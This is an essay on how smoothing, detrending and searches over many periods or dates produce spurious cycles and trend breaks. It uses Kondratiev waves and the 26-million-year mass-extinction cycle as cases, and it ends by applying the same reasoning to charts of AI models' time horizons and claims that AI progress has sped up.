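Even the longest series contain only about two and a half waves. The peaks in English prices are 59 and 47 years apart, an average of 53. Two gaps are too few to estimate the typical gap well, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the average runs from below zero to about 129 years.

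### Waves from lottery numbers

Eugen Slutsky, who worked under Kondratiev at the institute, showed in a 1927 paper that adding up chance events can produce waves. The expanded English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutsky, 1937), starts with the numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery loan. Slutsky took the last digit of each number, which gave a series close to white noise, and then added up every run of ten consecutive digits. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so the correlation between them is 0.9 and the sums move in waves. Slutsky drew 126 of the sums next to a quarterly index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves looked strikingly alike.

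He then added up the sums in the same way, which made the waves smoother. After discarding the smallest ripples, he found 83 half-waves in this series of 1,000 numbers. The standard deviation of their lengths was 48.6% of the average, compared with 47.0% for 93 real business cycles in 12 countries.

Some stretches were much more regular than that. Slutsky took 240 consecutive numbers from the series, subtracted five sine waves, and found that the remainder roughly followed a sixth sine wave for all six of its periods. Elsewhere a rhythm lasted three or four periods before giving way to another. He pointed out that anyone with only a short series, as economists usually have, would be tempted to call such a stretch strictly periodic. The standard test for hidden cycles at the time would not have prevented this mistake, because it assumed that successive observations were independent.

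Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, distinguishes two ways of reading these results. On the statistical reading, the analyst creates the waves by averaging the data. On the other, the economy itself adds up random events, so the waves are real but have random causes. Slutsky's own example was a harvest, which depends on many days of rain. He thought economists were right to believe that business cycles are approximately periodic. The likeness between his sums and the English index shows that chance could have produced cycles like the English ones, but not that it did.

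The British statistician Udny Yule found another way to get cycles from random shocks, also in 1927. In his equation, each value depends on the previous two and on a new shock ε:

x(t) = a·x(t−1) − b·x(t−2) + ε(t).

Pollock (2014) writes in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics* that the resulting cycles can be regular enough to suggest a mechanical origin. With a = 1.885 and b = 0.9025, for example, the swings last about 50 steps. Without new shocks, a swing would shrink to 8% of its height within one period. The shocks keep the swings going but also shift the peaks. An economy that worked this way would have a typical wave length, but its peaks would not come at fixed intervals, so forecasts made by repeatedly adding 50 years to the last peak would get worse the further ahead they went.

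Averaging white noise over nine years cannot explain Kondratiev's waves by itself. If the noise follows a bell curve, its nine-year average rises through its mean about once every 13 years. For a 50-year wave to appear, the series must have contained slow movements before it was averaged.

### Kuznets's twenty-year swings

The American economist Simon Kuznets reported swings of about 20 years in economic growth. He knew of the danger Slutsky had described. According to Barnett, Kuznets had run his own experiments on random series in 1929 and seen that one extreme value raises or lowers every average that includes it. He wrote that if business cycles were accumulated chance events, the whole discussion of their causes would be superfluous.

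To find the longer swings, Kuznets took five-year averages and then the difference between averages ten years apart. In 1968 Howrey traced the swings to this procedure. Pollock gives its gain as

|2 sin(5ω/2) sin(5ω) / (5 sin(ω/2))|,

which is largest for cycles of about 20 years. These come out 1.8 times as high as they went in, and their variance, which depends on the square of the height, becomes 3.3 times as large. Applied to white noise, which contains cycles of all lengths in equal strength, the procedure returns a series dominated by swings of about 20 years.

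The table compares the gains of three common operations. The last column is for year-on-year differencing, which also removes a trend, by replacing each value with its change from the previous year.

| Length of cycle | Nine-year average | Kuznets's procedure | Year-on-year difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.95 | 1.16 | 0.13 |
| 20 years | 0.70 | 1.81 | 0.31 |
| 9 years | 0 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
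| 5 years | 0.11 | 0 | 1.18 |

### Subtracting a trend from a random walk

Kondratiev also detrended his data, which can produce waves as long as his. Nelson and Kang showed in 1981 that subtracting a fitted straight line from a random walk leaves a dominant cycle that lengthens with the record, whereas a real cycle would keep its length. Pollock, working from their formula, puts the false cycle's frequency at 1.265 cycles per record. A detrended random walk therefore appears to have a 25-year cycle if the record covers 32 years, a 51-year cycle if it covers 64 and a 101-year cycle if it covers 128.

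Part of the effect would appear in any series, not only in a random walk. The remainders from a least-squares line average zero and have no slope, so they must change sign at least twice. A single change from negative to positive would leave an upward slope. By the same reasoning, a parabola leaves at least three changes of sign and a cubic at least four. Four changes of sign divide a record into five stretches, alternately above and below the trend, which makes two and a half waves.

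Kondratiev subtracted a cubic trend from English prices and found two and a half waves in the remainders. He fitted the trend to a 135-year record, and dividing that record into five equal stretches, each half a wave, gives a wave length of 54 years. The waves he dated average 53 years. The next table makes the same comparison for six of his series. The fourth column shows the wave length if the remainders changed sign as rarely as possible and at equal intervals, and the last column shows the length that Hecht measured from the smoothed remainders.

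| Series | Trend | Length of record | Wave with the fewest possible sign changes | Measured wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English wholesale prices | cubic | 135 years | 54 years | 56 years |
| English cotton workers' wages | cubic | 107 years | 43 years | 41 years |
| English government bonds | cubic | 107 years | 43 years | 52 years |
| French coal consumption | cubic | 87 years | 35 years | 40 years |
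| French government bonds | straight line | 109 years | 73 years | 52 years |
| English farm workers' wages | straight line | 125 years | 83 years | 49 years |

In the four series with cubic trends, the number of waves is close to the minimum that removing such a trend produces in any data, so it is little evidence of a cycle. The two series with straight-line trends have about one wave more than the minimum. Detrending doesn't guarantee that extra wave, but a slowly wandering series could easily have one.

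With Hecht's refitted trends, shorter records also show shorter waves. The waves average 51 years in the seven series that begin before 1820 and 42 years in the nine that begin later. Detrended random walks would show the same pattern. Another possible explanation is that the waves became shorter over time, since the later series miss the long interval between the peaks of about 1814 and 1873. Kondratiev's data cannot separate these explanations.

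### Evidence for real waves

Pollock objects to the claim that filters create cycles. A filter can only strengthen or weaken cycles that are already in the data, so he thinks it is inaccurate, though tolerable, to say that Slutsky's or Kuznets's averaging induced the cycles in their results. He accepts the word "spurious" for the cycles in a detrended random walk, but denies that an economy is a random walk. Limits on capacity and resources check an economy's booms, and enterprise and consumers' wishes lift it out of slumps. He thinks the comparison with a random walk starts to fail once the detrended data contain more than two or three major cycles.

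Pollock's example is quarterly British household consumption from 1955 to 1994. After he subtracts a straight line from the logarithms, the remaining movement falls into two groups. Cycles of four years or longer make up the business cycle, and cycles of a year or less come from the seasons, with almost nothing in between. A filter that separates the groups reveals a component that exists independently of the filter. Pollock also defends the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a popular tool that subtracts a flexible trend. It moves part of the business cycle into the trend, and he concedes only that it makes the remaining fluctuations look too regular.

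Pollock's defence works well for business cycles, which recur many times in 40 years of data. It helps Kondratiev much less, because his longest series contain two and a half waves, few enough that Pollock still accepts the comparison with a random walk. A 50-year wave also cannot be cleanly separated from the trend in a 135-year record, because a cubic trend bends on nearly the same time scale. The analyst therefore chooses how much of the slow movement to count as trend and how much as wave.

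Hecht tried to avoid this problem by estimating the trend and the cycles together in a single statistical model. Across 16 of Kondratiev's series, the long wave averaged 49.3 years, compared with 47.9 years from Kondratiev's published dates, and Hecht concluded that the 50-year wave is real. The individual estimates ranged from 39 years for English cast iron to 61 for French prices. Hecht also estimated a damping factor, which is 1 for a wave that would continue forever without new shocks. The estimates averaged 0.996, and Hecht took this as evidence that capitalism generates the waves from within. In half of the series, the estimate was exactly 1.0000, meaning that a perfect sine wave fitted best. But each series has only two or three humps, so there is little chance of seeing such a wave fail to repeat.

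Older and longer data give mixed results. For English wholesale prices from 1661 to 1790, Hecht's three methods gave a wavelength of 49 to 58 years, but the record covers only about one and a half waves. English wheat prices, a longer record from 1600 to 1790, showed no 50-year wave. The same methods gave 32 to 39 years, and the statistical model's direct estimate was 16 years.

Other researchers have used methods that allow the length of a cycle to change over time. Hecht cites a wavelet study by Gallegati and colleagues of prices from 1791 to 2012, in which the long wave averaged about 58 years in Britain and France and 51 in the United States. Much of that period came after Kondratiev's data ended, so the study is stronger evidence than another analysis of his own series. But prices have risen in most years since the 1930s, so the later waves appear only as deviations from a slower movement,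 and the analyst has to choose how to separate the two. An earlier study by van Ewijk used spectral analysis, which splits a series into sine waves of different lengths. He confirmed a long wave, mostly in prices, in data up to 1930 but could not confirm it in data up to 1977. He considered three full waves the minimum for the method.

In *Spurious Periodicities in Cliometric Series*, Kufenko (2016) tested for shorter cycles in the output of six countries from 1820 to 2010. He filtered each series to remove slow movements, separately calculated its year-on-year differences, and looked for cycles that stood out from random noise in both versions. In the filtered data, every country had a peak at a cycle length between 15 and 24 years, the range of Kuznets's swings. None of these peaks stood out in the differenced data, so he judged them probably spurious. An eight-year British cycle narrowly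 stood out from noise in both versions, as did several cycles of two to five years in other countries.

Kufenko's test can miss a real 20-year cycle because differencing shrinks a cycle of that length to less than a third of its height, while roughly doubling a two-year one. His filter also excludes cycles longer than 25 years, so his results don't bear directly on Kondratiev's waves. He reports that Metz, another economist, reapplied Kondratiev's method to production data and found a 37-year cycle. Metz also suggested that long waves could come from shocks and structural breaks.

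Prices in several countries rose and fell over decades in the nineteenth century, and their turning points roughly coincided. This is weaker confirmation than 25 series might suggest, because trade and finance linked these economies. Two English series can also provide nearly the same evidence. Hecht found a correlation of −0.93 between English wholesale prices and English bond prices after both were detrended and smoothed. The price peaks of 1814 and 1920 also came at the end of major wars. The evidence for a wave of regular length is poor, since the estimates depend on the trend, the country and the record.

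According to Day, in *The Theory of Long Waves*, Kondratiev placed the start of a downswing in 1920 and used his waves to forecast long depressions and brief recoveries. The Great Depression fits this forecast, but the American boom of the 1920s does not. Projecting forward by the two intervals between his English price peaks would put the next peak anywhere from 1967 to 1979.

### The same operations in AI charts

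An analyst who fits a straight line to AI models' time horizons on a logarithmic axis is also detrending. Over time, the points must cross a least-squares line at least twice, however AI progress behaves. If they cross exactly twice, progress seems to be accelerating when the middle points lie below the line and slowing when they lie above it. A random walk with steady drift often produces one of these shapes.

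AI charts also process data in a way that Kondratiev did not. Their trend lines usually follow the best model so far and leave out new releases that score lower than an earlier one. This makes the series a running maximum, which cannot fall.

The best score to date tends to rise as more AI models are released, even if the models don't improve. Suppose that every model has the same true ability and that its measured score differs from it by random errors that follow a bell curve. The expected best score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average among 10 models, 2.5 among 100, and 3.2 among 1,000. The nth release has a one in n chance of setting a record, so 100 equal models would produce about five records, which would look like progress on a chart that showed only records.

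More frequent releases make the line climb faster. With 10 releases a year, the expected record takes nine years to climb from 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, because the total number of releases has to grow from 10 to 100. With 50 releases a year, the same climb takes less than two years.

METR's confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of how much this matters for time horizons. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. This probably overstates the relevant error, because some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which shifts all AI models together. If 26 AI models, the number in Nguyen and Fithian's data, had the same true horizon and errors of this size, luck alone would be expected to put the best score 1.8 doublings above the average, a factor of about 3.4.

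The actual rise is far larger. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, 48 times (5.6 doublings) the longest of the GPT-4 period, 15 minutes. With errors of 0.9 doublings, it would take billions of equally able AI models for the best to come out that far ahead by chance. Most of the rise in time horizons must therefore be real, at least on METR's tasks.

When AI models really are improving quickly, the running maximum distorts the slope of the trend much less than its level. New models soon beat even a lucky result from an old one, so only recent releases can hold the record. The record usually includes some luck, which raises the whole line by a similar amount and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

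The slope does change while the number of competitors is growing. If the record goes to the best of two equally able models, luck is expected to raise it by 0.56 standard deviations. With five such models, the expected boost is 1.16. The difference is about half a doubling on METR's chart. If the number of competitors rose from two to five over one year, a true doubling time of seven months would look like 5.3 months that year. An analyst could mistake this for faster AI progress, although part of the measured growth would come from developers releasing more models.

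Errors in single measurements also bias a running maximum upward. A score that is too high by one doubling can stand as the record for several months while better AI models come out, whereas a score that is too low may only delay a new record until the next good model. Retesting each record-holder on new tasks would remove much of this bias, because luck in the first test would not carry over to the second.

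## Searching for a period: the 26-million-year cycle of mass extinctions

Unlike Kondratiev's records, the extinction record is long enough to test for regularity, since it could contain nine cycles of 26 million years. But Raup and Sepkoski did not know the cycle's length in advance, so they tried 49 lengths. Much of the dispute since 1984 has been about how much that search weakens their result.

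### How the test worked

Raup and Sepkoski counted a stage as a peak if a larger share of families went extinct in it than in the stages just before and after, however small the difference. The smallest of their 12 peaks, about 243 million years ago, came only from losses among the ammonoids, shelled relatives of the squid. Raup and Sepkoski thought this peak might be spurious but kept it for consistency. They dated each peak to the end of its stage, because geologists often drew stage boundaries where many fossils disappear.

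For each cycle length, a computer laid a row of evenly spaced dates over the record, measured the distance from each peak to the nearest date, and slid the row to the position that fit best. The standard deviation of the distances then measured the misfit. This method doesn't use the gaps between peaks, so one missing or extra peak changes the result little. For 26 million years, the standard deviation was 3.85 million years, and no shuffled series fit as well. If the peaks fell at random, the distances would spread evenly from −13 to +13 million years, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 million years (26/√12) before any sliding.

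The fit is much better in the recent part of the record. The last four peaks came 91, 65, 38 and 11 million years ago, at intervals of 26, 27 and 27 million years. The gaps between the earlier peaks range from 5 to 34 million years, and three of those peaks miss the predicted dates by 6 to 8 million years. When Raup and Sepkoski tested the two halves of the record separately, cycles of 24 to 27 million years fit one half best, and cycles of 28 or 29 million years fit the other. They found no cycle in rocks older than 250 million years, but suspected that poor dating of those rocks could be hiding one.

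### The search for a cause

Raup and Sepkoski could not believe that life or the Earth alone would produce a cycle tens of millions of years long, so they favoured a cause in space. Two teams of astronomers soon proposed that the Sun has an unseen companion star, later called Nemesis, which disturbs the distant cloud of comets every 26 million years and sends some toward the Earth. Others suggested that the cause was the Sun's regular passage through the crowded middle plane of the galaxy.

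An explanation like this makes a pattern look stronger, because 26 million years no longer seems merely the best of 49 attempts. But nobody had observed the star, so its proponents could give it whatever orbit matched the fossils. The galactic explanation had a similar weakness. Feng and Bailer-Jones (2013) point out in *Assessing the Influence of the Solar Orbit on Terrestrial Biodiversity* that astronomers know the Sun's past path too poorly to determine its period, and that authors naturally chose the value that matched the fossils.

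In 1984 Rampino and Stothers reported a correlation of 0.996 between the dates of nine extinctions and the Sun's crossings of the galactic plane. *The evidence for and against astronomical impacts on climate change* (Bailer-Jones, 2009) shows that this means little, because any two lists that only increase will correlate strongly. The same nine dates have a correlation of 0.986 with the first nine prime numbers.

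*Nemesis Reconsidered* (Melott and Bambach, 2010) reported a 27-million-year extinction cycle that kept its length and timing through about 500 million years. Nemesis, the companion star proposed to explain the cycle, could not have had such a regular orbit, because the orbit would have been too wide. The longer record therefore strengthened the case for the cycle but ruled out its best-known explanation.

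### The look-elsewhere effect

If noise has a probability p of producing a convincing cycle at one chosen length, the chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. The chance that it fails at all of N independent lengths is (1 − p)^N. The global p-value, which is the chance of a false cycle somewhere in the search, is therefore

global p = 1 − (1 − local p)^N.

If a search tests 20 independent cycle lengths and the strongest has a local p-value of 0.01, the global p-value is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18. A search of data with no cycle would therefore produce a result at least this strong almost one time in five. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and they call the ratio of the global to the local p-value the trial factor. The same correction applies when searching for an unknown date at which a trend changed.

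Raup and Sepkoski tried 49 cycle lengths, but these amounted to only about 16 independent tests, because cycles of similar length predict similar extinction dates. Over their record of about 242 million years, a 26-million-year cycle completes 9.3 rounds and a 27-million-year cycle completes 9.0. If the dates of the two cycles match in the middle of the record, they are only 4 or 5 million years apart at its ends, so a series of extinctions that fits one cycle will usually fit the other. Two lengths give nearly independent tests only if they differ by about one full round over the whole record. The lengths tried ranged from 60 million years, which gives 4 rounds, to 12 million years, which gives 20, a difference of 16 rounds.

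Raup and Sepkoski saw the problem and measured it by running the complete search on shuffled series and counting how often chance produced a group of neighbouring cycle lengths as significant as theirs. With the stages in their true order, this happened in 4 of 500 trials, a global p of 0.008. However, they counted only groups at lengths below 30 million years. Almost all the chance groups occurred at longer lengths, which they had also searched, and a strong cycle of 40 million years would presumably have been a discovery too. In a 1986 paper, they reported that 23 of 500 random series had a cycle of some length with a local p below 0.001. That makes the global p 0.046 and the trial factor 46, nearly three times the number of separate tests.

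Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, explain why the trial factor can be so large. Their problem was the search for a new particle of unknown mass, which would show up as a bump somewhere in a chart of collision energies. For each possible mass, a statistic q measures how much a bump there improves the fit. As the mass varies, q traces a wavy curve. For this curve to exceed a level c anywhere, it must either start above c or cross it from below at least once. This gives the bound

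P(highest q > c) ≤ P(q > c at one fixed mass) + ⟨N(c)⟩,

where ⟨N(c)⟩ is the expected number of upward crossings when there is no particle. Crossings of a high level are so rare that counting them directly could take ten million simulations. Crossings of a low level c₀ are common, and the statistician Robert Davies had worked out how their number falls as the level rises. When the size of the bump is the only thing fitted at each mass,

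⟨N(c)⟩ = ⟨N(c₀)⟩ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2).

In Gross and Vitells's example, 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 crossings of the level 0.5. A bump of three standard deviations has q = 9 and a local p of 0.0027. The expected number of crossings at that level is 4.34 × e^(−4.25) ≈ 0.062, so the global p is at most 0.065 and the trial factor about 24. For a bump of five standard deviations, the same calculation gives a trial factor of 37. For strong bumps the factor is approximately

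1 + √(π/2) × 𝒩 × Z,

where 𝒩 is the effective number of independent regions (5.58 in this example) and Z is the local strength in standard deviations. The factor grows with Z because the analyst also adjusts the position of the bump within each region to get the best fit. Something similar happens when an analyst adjusts the length of a cycle.

A discovery can survive the correction. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, give the Higgs boson as an example. One of the two teams that found it reported a signal of 5.9 standard deviations before the correction. Allowing for every mass the team had searched multiplied the p-value by about 100, which still left a signal of 5.1 standard deviations.

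Grosso and colleagues also point out that "elsewhere" has no single definition. It can mean one chart, all the charts in a research programme or everything a laboratory does, and each wider definition makes the same bump less surprising. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, and concluded that several would reach four standard deviations by chance. A colleague wrote a computer program that hid an experimenter's real chart among a hundred simulated ones that contained only noise. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated charts as significant and dismissed his own.

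Researchers have looked for cycles in fossils, craters, volcanism, sea level and reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. Raup himself reported a 30-million-year cycle in magnetic reversals in 1985, then retracted it after Lutz showed that the length of the record had determined the length of the cycle. No p-value for the extinction cycle accounts for all these searches. Even the correction for a single search is large, as Bailer-Jones's collected figures in the next table show.

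| Record | Claimed cycle | Local p | Global p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mass extinctions, 1986 | 26 million years | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| Seven kinds of geological event combined, 1992 | 26 million years | 0.0001 | 0.045 |
| Number of marine genera, 2005 | 62 million years | about 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Number of marine genera, 2005 | 140 million years | below 0.01 | 0.13 |

### Objections to the 1984 result

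Hoffman argued in 1985 that random data would have a peak about every fourth stage, and four stages last about 25 million years. Raup and Sepkoski replied that their evidence was the regularity of the peaks, not their average spacing. That answer fits the last four peaks well but the earlier ones poorly.

Stigler and Wagner raised a more lasting objection in 1987. They repeated the test and agreed that the series was not random (p = 0.006). But they found that series with no cycle could pass the test, including moving averages of random numbers, the kind of series Slutsky had used to imitate business cycles. Kitchell and Pena had already found that an equation like Yule's, in which each value depends on the previous five plus a random shock, fitted the extinction data better than a regular cycle.

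The stage lengths made a false result of about 26 million years especially likely. According to the magazine American Scientist, the 125 million years between 238 and 113 million years ago had to be divided into 20 stages, most of which lacked good dates. The stages were made as equal as possible and their lengths were rounded to whole numbers, which gave the sequence 7, 6, 6, 6, repeated five times. The stage lengths therefore had a 25-million-year cycle of their own. From 219 to 125 million years ago, Raup and Sepkoski's peaks are 25, 19, 12, 19 and 19 million years apart, which is exactly four, three, two, three and three of these stages, so the dates of those peaks are little more than a count of stages.

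Raup and Sepkoski had anticipated part of this. They argued that a cycle in the time scale might itself reflect extinctions, since geologists had used extinctions to place the boundaries. This is a reasonable argument where geologists drew the boundaries from fossils, but it can't explain a pattern that came from rounding.

Bailer-Jones also puts the errors in the dates at 6 million years or more, 23% of the supposed cycle. Raup and Sepkoski argued that such errors could only blur a real cycle and make it harder to find. When they allowed for dating errors in 1986, their p-value rose from below 0.0002 to 0.05. Heisler and Tremaine simulated eight perfectly regular extinctions and added random dating errors of 23%. Their test found the cycle only 55% of the time, and they concluded that the reported cycle was a fluke or the product of biased data. Bailer-Jones rejects that conclusion because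 a test with a 55% chance of detecting a real cycle could easily have found one.

Raup and Sepkoski also chose how many peaks to use, 12 in 1984 and 8 in 1986. Patterson and Smith claimed in 1987 that three quarters of the family extinctions in the data were artefacts of classification. For example, a family may vanish from the catalogue because its members evolved into a group with a different name.

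### A 62-million-year cycle and better dates

In 2005 Rohde and Muller studied how the number of marine genera, a finer unit than families, changed over the last 542 million years. They subtracted a cubic trend and found a cycle of 62 million years. Subtracting a cubic trend leaves at least two and a half waves, which here would each be about 217 million years long, so detrending alone does not explain a 62-million-year cycle. Detrending does affect the cycle's strength, since Cornette found no significant cycle in the data without it. The cycle also fits the last 150 million years badly. Smith and McGowan suggested that it came from changes in the amount of rock available to fossil hunters.

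*Analysis of periodicity of extinction using the 2012 geological timescale* (Melott and Bambach, 2013) tested the shorter cycle again using revised dates. Melott and Bambach reasoned that if the cycle came from errors in the old time scale, correcting the dates should have weakened it. In Sepkoski's later catalogue of over 35,000 genera, divided into 164 intervals, they found a 27-million-year cycle over the last 470 million years, with p ≈ 0.02. The cycle was a million years longer because the new dates had lengthened the time since the Permian by about 3%. They found a similar cycle in the Paleobiology Database, which other researchers had compiled separately.

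In the same work, Melott and Bambach answered the objection about stage lengths. Lieberman and Melott (2007), in *Considering the Case for Biodiversity Cycles*, had found a 27-million-year pattern in the lengths of the intervals on a time scale from 2004. Melott and Bambach found no such pattern on the 2012 scale, but the cycle in extinctions remained.

Melott and Bambach then identified the 19 intervals in which extinction peaked both in total and per million years, in four different versions of Sepkoski's data. Ten of them fell within 3 million years of the dates that the cycle predicts. These windows cover 22% of the time, so about four of the 19 would fall inside them by chance, and the probability of ten or more is 0.004. But Melott and Bambach took the predicted dates from a cycle fitted to the same catalogue, so some agreement was likely in advance, and the calculation doesn't account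 for this.

Results from other selections of the data vary widely. The 27-million-year peak was not significant in two stricter versions of the catalogue, but p was far below 0.001 in another team's version, which merged some intervals. Fourteen intervals narrowly missed the definition of strong extinction, and only one of these fell near a predicted date. Melott and Bambach infer that something in the cycle makes extinctions more severe when they happen, but the pattern would look the same if the choice of the 19 strong extinctions had produced the cycle.

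### Crater ages

If comets caused the extinctions, their craters should show the same cycle. In 1984 Alvarez and Muller reported a 28.4-million-year cycle in crater ages. Jetsu and Pelt (2000), in *The "human" statistics of terrestrial impact cratering rate*, traced it to rounding. Geologists often publish ages as whole numbers, and a search for cycles can pick up the even spacing of those numbers. Jetsu and Pelt wrote that researchers had spent over a decade rediscovering "the regularities of our own integer number system". Grieve and colleagues showed in 1988 that if half of all impacts are random, a test can detect a cycle with 99% confidence only when the dating errors are less than a tenth of the cycle's length. Errors in crater ages were about 5 million years, so the test could not detect a cycle shorter than 50 million years with that confidence.

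Rampino and Caldeira reexamined the question in 2015 using 37 craters and eight extinctions from the last 260 million years. They found cycles of about 26 million years in both, with matching timing. Agreement between two kinds of record is better evidence than a cycle in one, provided neither set of dates influenced the other. Two years later, Erlykin and colleagues concluded that many of the cycles claimed for mass extinctions were not statistically significant.

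### Comparing periodic and random histories

Bailer-Jones showed what it takes to turn a p-value into the probability that a cycle is real. Suppose that a real cycle and pure chance are equally likely beforehand. A test would find a real cycle 55% of the time, by Heisler and Tremaine's estimate, and would find a false one 4.6% of the time, by Raup and Sepkoski's own simulations. The probability that a detected cycle is real is then

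0.55 / (0.55 + 0.046) ≈ 0.92.

Someone who gave a real cycle a 5% chance beforehand would raise that to 39% on the same evidence. Both figures are too high because they assume that pure chance is the only alternative to a real cycle. Stigler and Wagner's moving averages are another alternative, and they produce false cycles more often than pure chance does.

Feng and Bailer-Jones compared the alternatives directly. They took the dates of 18 mass extinctions in the last 550 million years and asked how probable these dates were under different histories. In the uniform history, a mass extinction is equally likely at any time. In the periodic history, the probability rises and falls like a cosine wave of length T and starting position β. The likelihood L(T, β) is the probability of the 18 dates for one such wave. Feng and Bailer-Jones then averaged it over all wave lengths from 10 to 100 million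 years and all starting positions:

evidence = average of L(T, β) over all T and β.

The best single wave made the extinction dates 255 times as probable as the uniform history did. Averaged over all waves, though, the dates were only 0.62 times as probable as under the uniform history, and this ratio is the Bayes factor. Waves that fit well are rare, and the rest predict the extinctions at the wrong times. If the whole average came from waves as good as the best one, they would make up 0.24% of the combinations of length and position. The best wave was about 60 million years long, close to Rohde and Muller's cycle, rather than 27 million.

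Feng and Bailer-Jones count one history as clearly better than another only if its evidence is at least ten times as large. By this standard, neither the periodic history nor the uniform one is clearly better, so the uniform one is enough to explain the data. The test also has little power to detect more complicated histories. The two found that if the Sun's actual orbit had driven extinctions, their data would probably not have revealed it.

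Melott and Bambach (2013), in *Do Periodicities in Extinction Survive a Revision of the Geological Timescale?*, made two main criticisms of this analysis. First, Feng and Bailer-Jones had used the older time scale and placed each extinction in the middle of its interval, although most large extinctions came at the end. When Melott and Bambach made the same choices with their own data, the p-value of the 27-million-year cycle rose from 0.02 to 0.2. Second, they thought the averaging diluted the evidence for a cycle whose length earlier work had already specified. They instead applied the Akaike criterion to Feng and Bailer-Jones's best fits, which gave the periodic history a probability of 89.5% among the 19 histories compared.

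Bailer-Jones and Feng (2013), in *Evidence for periodicities in the extinction record?*, answered that an analyst can't use the data to find the best cycle length and then test only that length on the same data. Every other history would have to be fitted the same way, and the most flexible one would fit best. They had already tried a narrower range of 50 to 80 million years, which included the best-fitting cycle, and the Bayes factor rose only to 1.5. They added that a cycle is poorly supported if it fades when the dates change slightly. *Comment on 'Investigations into the impact of astronomical phenomena'* (2015) repeated the criticisms, and the exchange ended without agreement.

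Most of the gap between 89.5% and a Bayes factor of 0.62 comes from the look-elsewhere effect. Under the Akaike criterion, the best wave gains 2 ln 255 ≈ 11.1 for its fit and loses 2 for each of its two parameters, so it wins easily. But the penalty is the same whether an analyst searches for cycles of 10 to 100 million years or only 26 to 28 million. Over 550 million years, a 10-million-year cycle repeats 55 times and a 100-million-year cycle 5.5 times, so the wide search amounts to about 50 separate tests. By the usual approximation, a single two-parameter wave would fit this well by chance about 0.4% of the time. With 50 tests, this becomes 1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%, and more if one allows for adjusting the cycle length within each test. Neither the corrected p-value nor the Bayes factor is strong evidence for a cycle.

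The remaining disagreement is about prior knowledge. If the 1984 paper had predicted a 27-million-year cycle, later researchers could fairly test that length alone, without correcting for a search across many lengths. The Paleobiology Database comes closest to providing such a test because its compilers worked separately from Sepkoski. However, its 11-million-year intervals are barely short enough to show a 27-million-year cycle. The older half of the record would be another good test, since Raup and Sepkoski had found no cycle there. But Melott and Bambach's main figures cover the whole 470 million years, including the part that first suggested the cycle.

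### The question since 2020

Toulis and Bean (2021), in *Randomization Inference of Periodicity in Unequally Spaced Time Series*, reanalysed Raup and Sepkoski's 1986 data to find which cycle lengths it could rule out, assuming a cycle exists. For each candidate length, they fitted a wave, randomly flipped the signs of the residuals (the differences between the data and the wave) to make artificial data, and checked how often another length beat the candidate by as much as in the real data. The strongest cycle was again about 26 million years, but they could not reject 30 million years (p = 0.56) or 35 million (p = 0.6), and they concluded that the discovery "cannot be confirmed". The last peak was 11 million years ago, so cycles of 26, 30 and 35 million years would put the next mass extinction 15, 19 and 24 million years from now, respectively.

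Researchers who cite the record still disagree about it. *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (2020) attributes extinctions to random events such as eruptions and impacts. *Influencias astronómicas sobre la evolución geológica y biológica de la tierra* (2025) presents the 26-million-year cycles in extinctions and craters as findings that suggest a common cause. The evidence favours random events but doesn't rule out a cycle. The strongest argument for a cycle is that it still appears with the 2012 dates, which removed the pattern in the stage lengths. But its statistical significance depends on which extinctions one counts and where in each interval one places them, and no one has found a mechanism that would produce such a regular cycle.

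## Searching for a turning point: has AI progress sped up?

An analyst looking for the date when AI progress sped up tries many possible dates, just as Raup and Sepkoski tried many cycle lengths, and the search weakens the result in the same way. The answer makes a large difference to forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours is 3.8 doublings short of a working month. AI models would reach a working month by February 2028 at the doubling time METR measured over 2019–2025, but by January 2027 at the doubling time it measured for models released since 2024.

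### Doubling times by start date

METR published the figures below in January 2026, when it replaced its old task suite. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days [162–223] | 196 days | 3.6-fold, 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days [129–211] | 131 days [107–161] | 4.6-fold, 6.9-fold |
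| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold, 17-fold |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The intervals come from resampling tasks and test runs, so they show how much the doubling time depends on the tasks. They don't account for the choice of start date, and METR gave no interval for the period since 2024.

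A later start date leaves fewer points, and a line fitted to few points has a very uncertain slope. If new AI models arrive at a steady rate, the slope's typical error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of points raised to the power 1.5, so halving the record makes the error about 2.8 times as large. If six models come out two months apart, each measurement is off by about half a doubling, and the true doubling time is seven months, the fitted doubling time will fall between 3.8 and 39 months in 95% of cases.

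METR's first hint of faster growth, a doubling every three to five months since 2024, was based on only six data points, according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The January 2026 figures use more models and also suggest faster growth. But anyone who compares several start dates and reports the fastest growth will tend to pick a short, recent window, because short windows give the most extreme slopes, both high and low. Starting the line in 2024 after noticing that the latest points lie above the old trend is a way of searching for a breakpoint, a date when the slope changes.

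### How much higher the bar must be

Statisticians compare a straight line with a line that bends at a chosen date by computing

q = n ln(S₀ / S₁),

where n is the number of points, S₀ is the sum of squared errors around the straight line and S₁ is the sum around the bent one. This is the drop in −2 ln L that AIC and BIC weigh against their penalties. If the true trend is straight, the noise is white and the analyst fixed the date in advance, q exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of long series.

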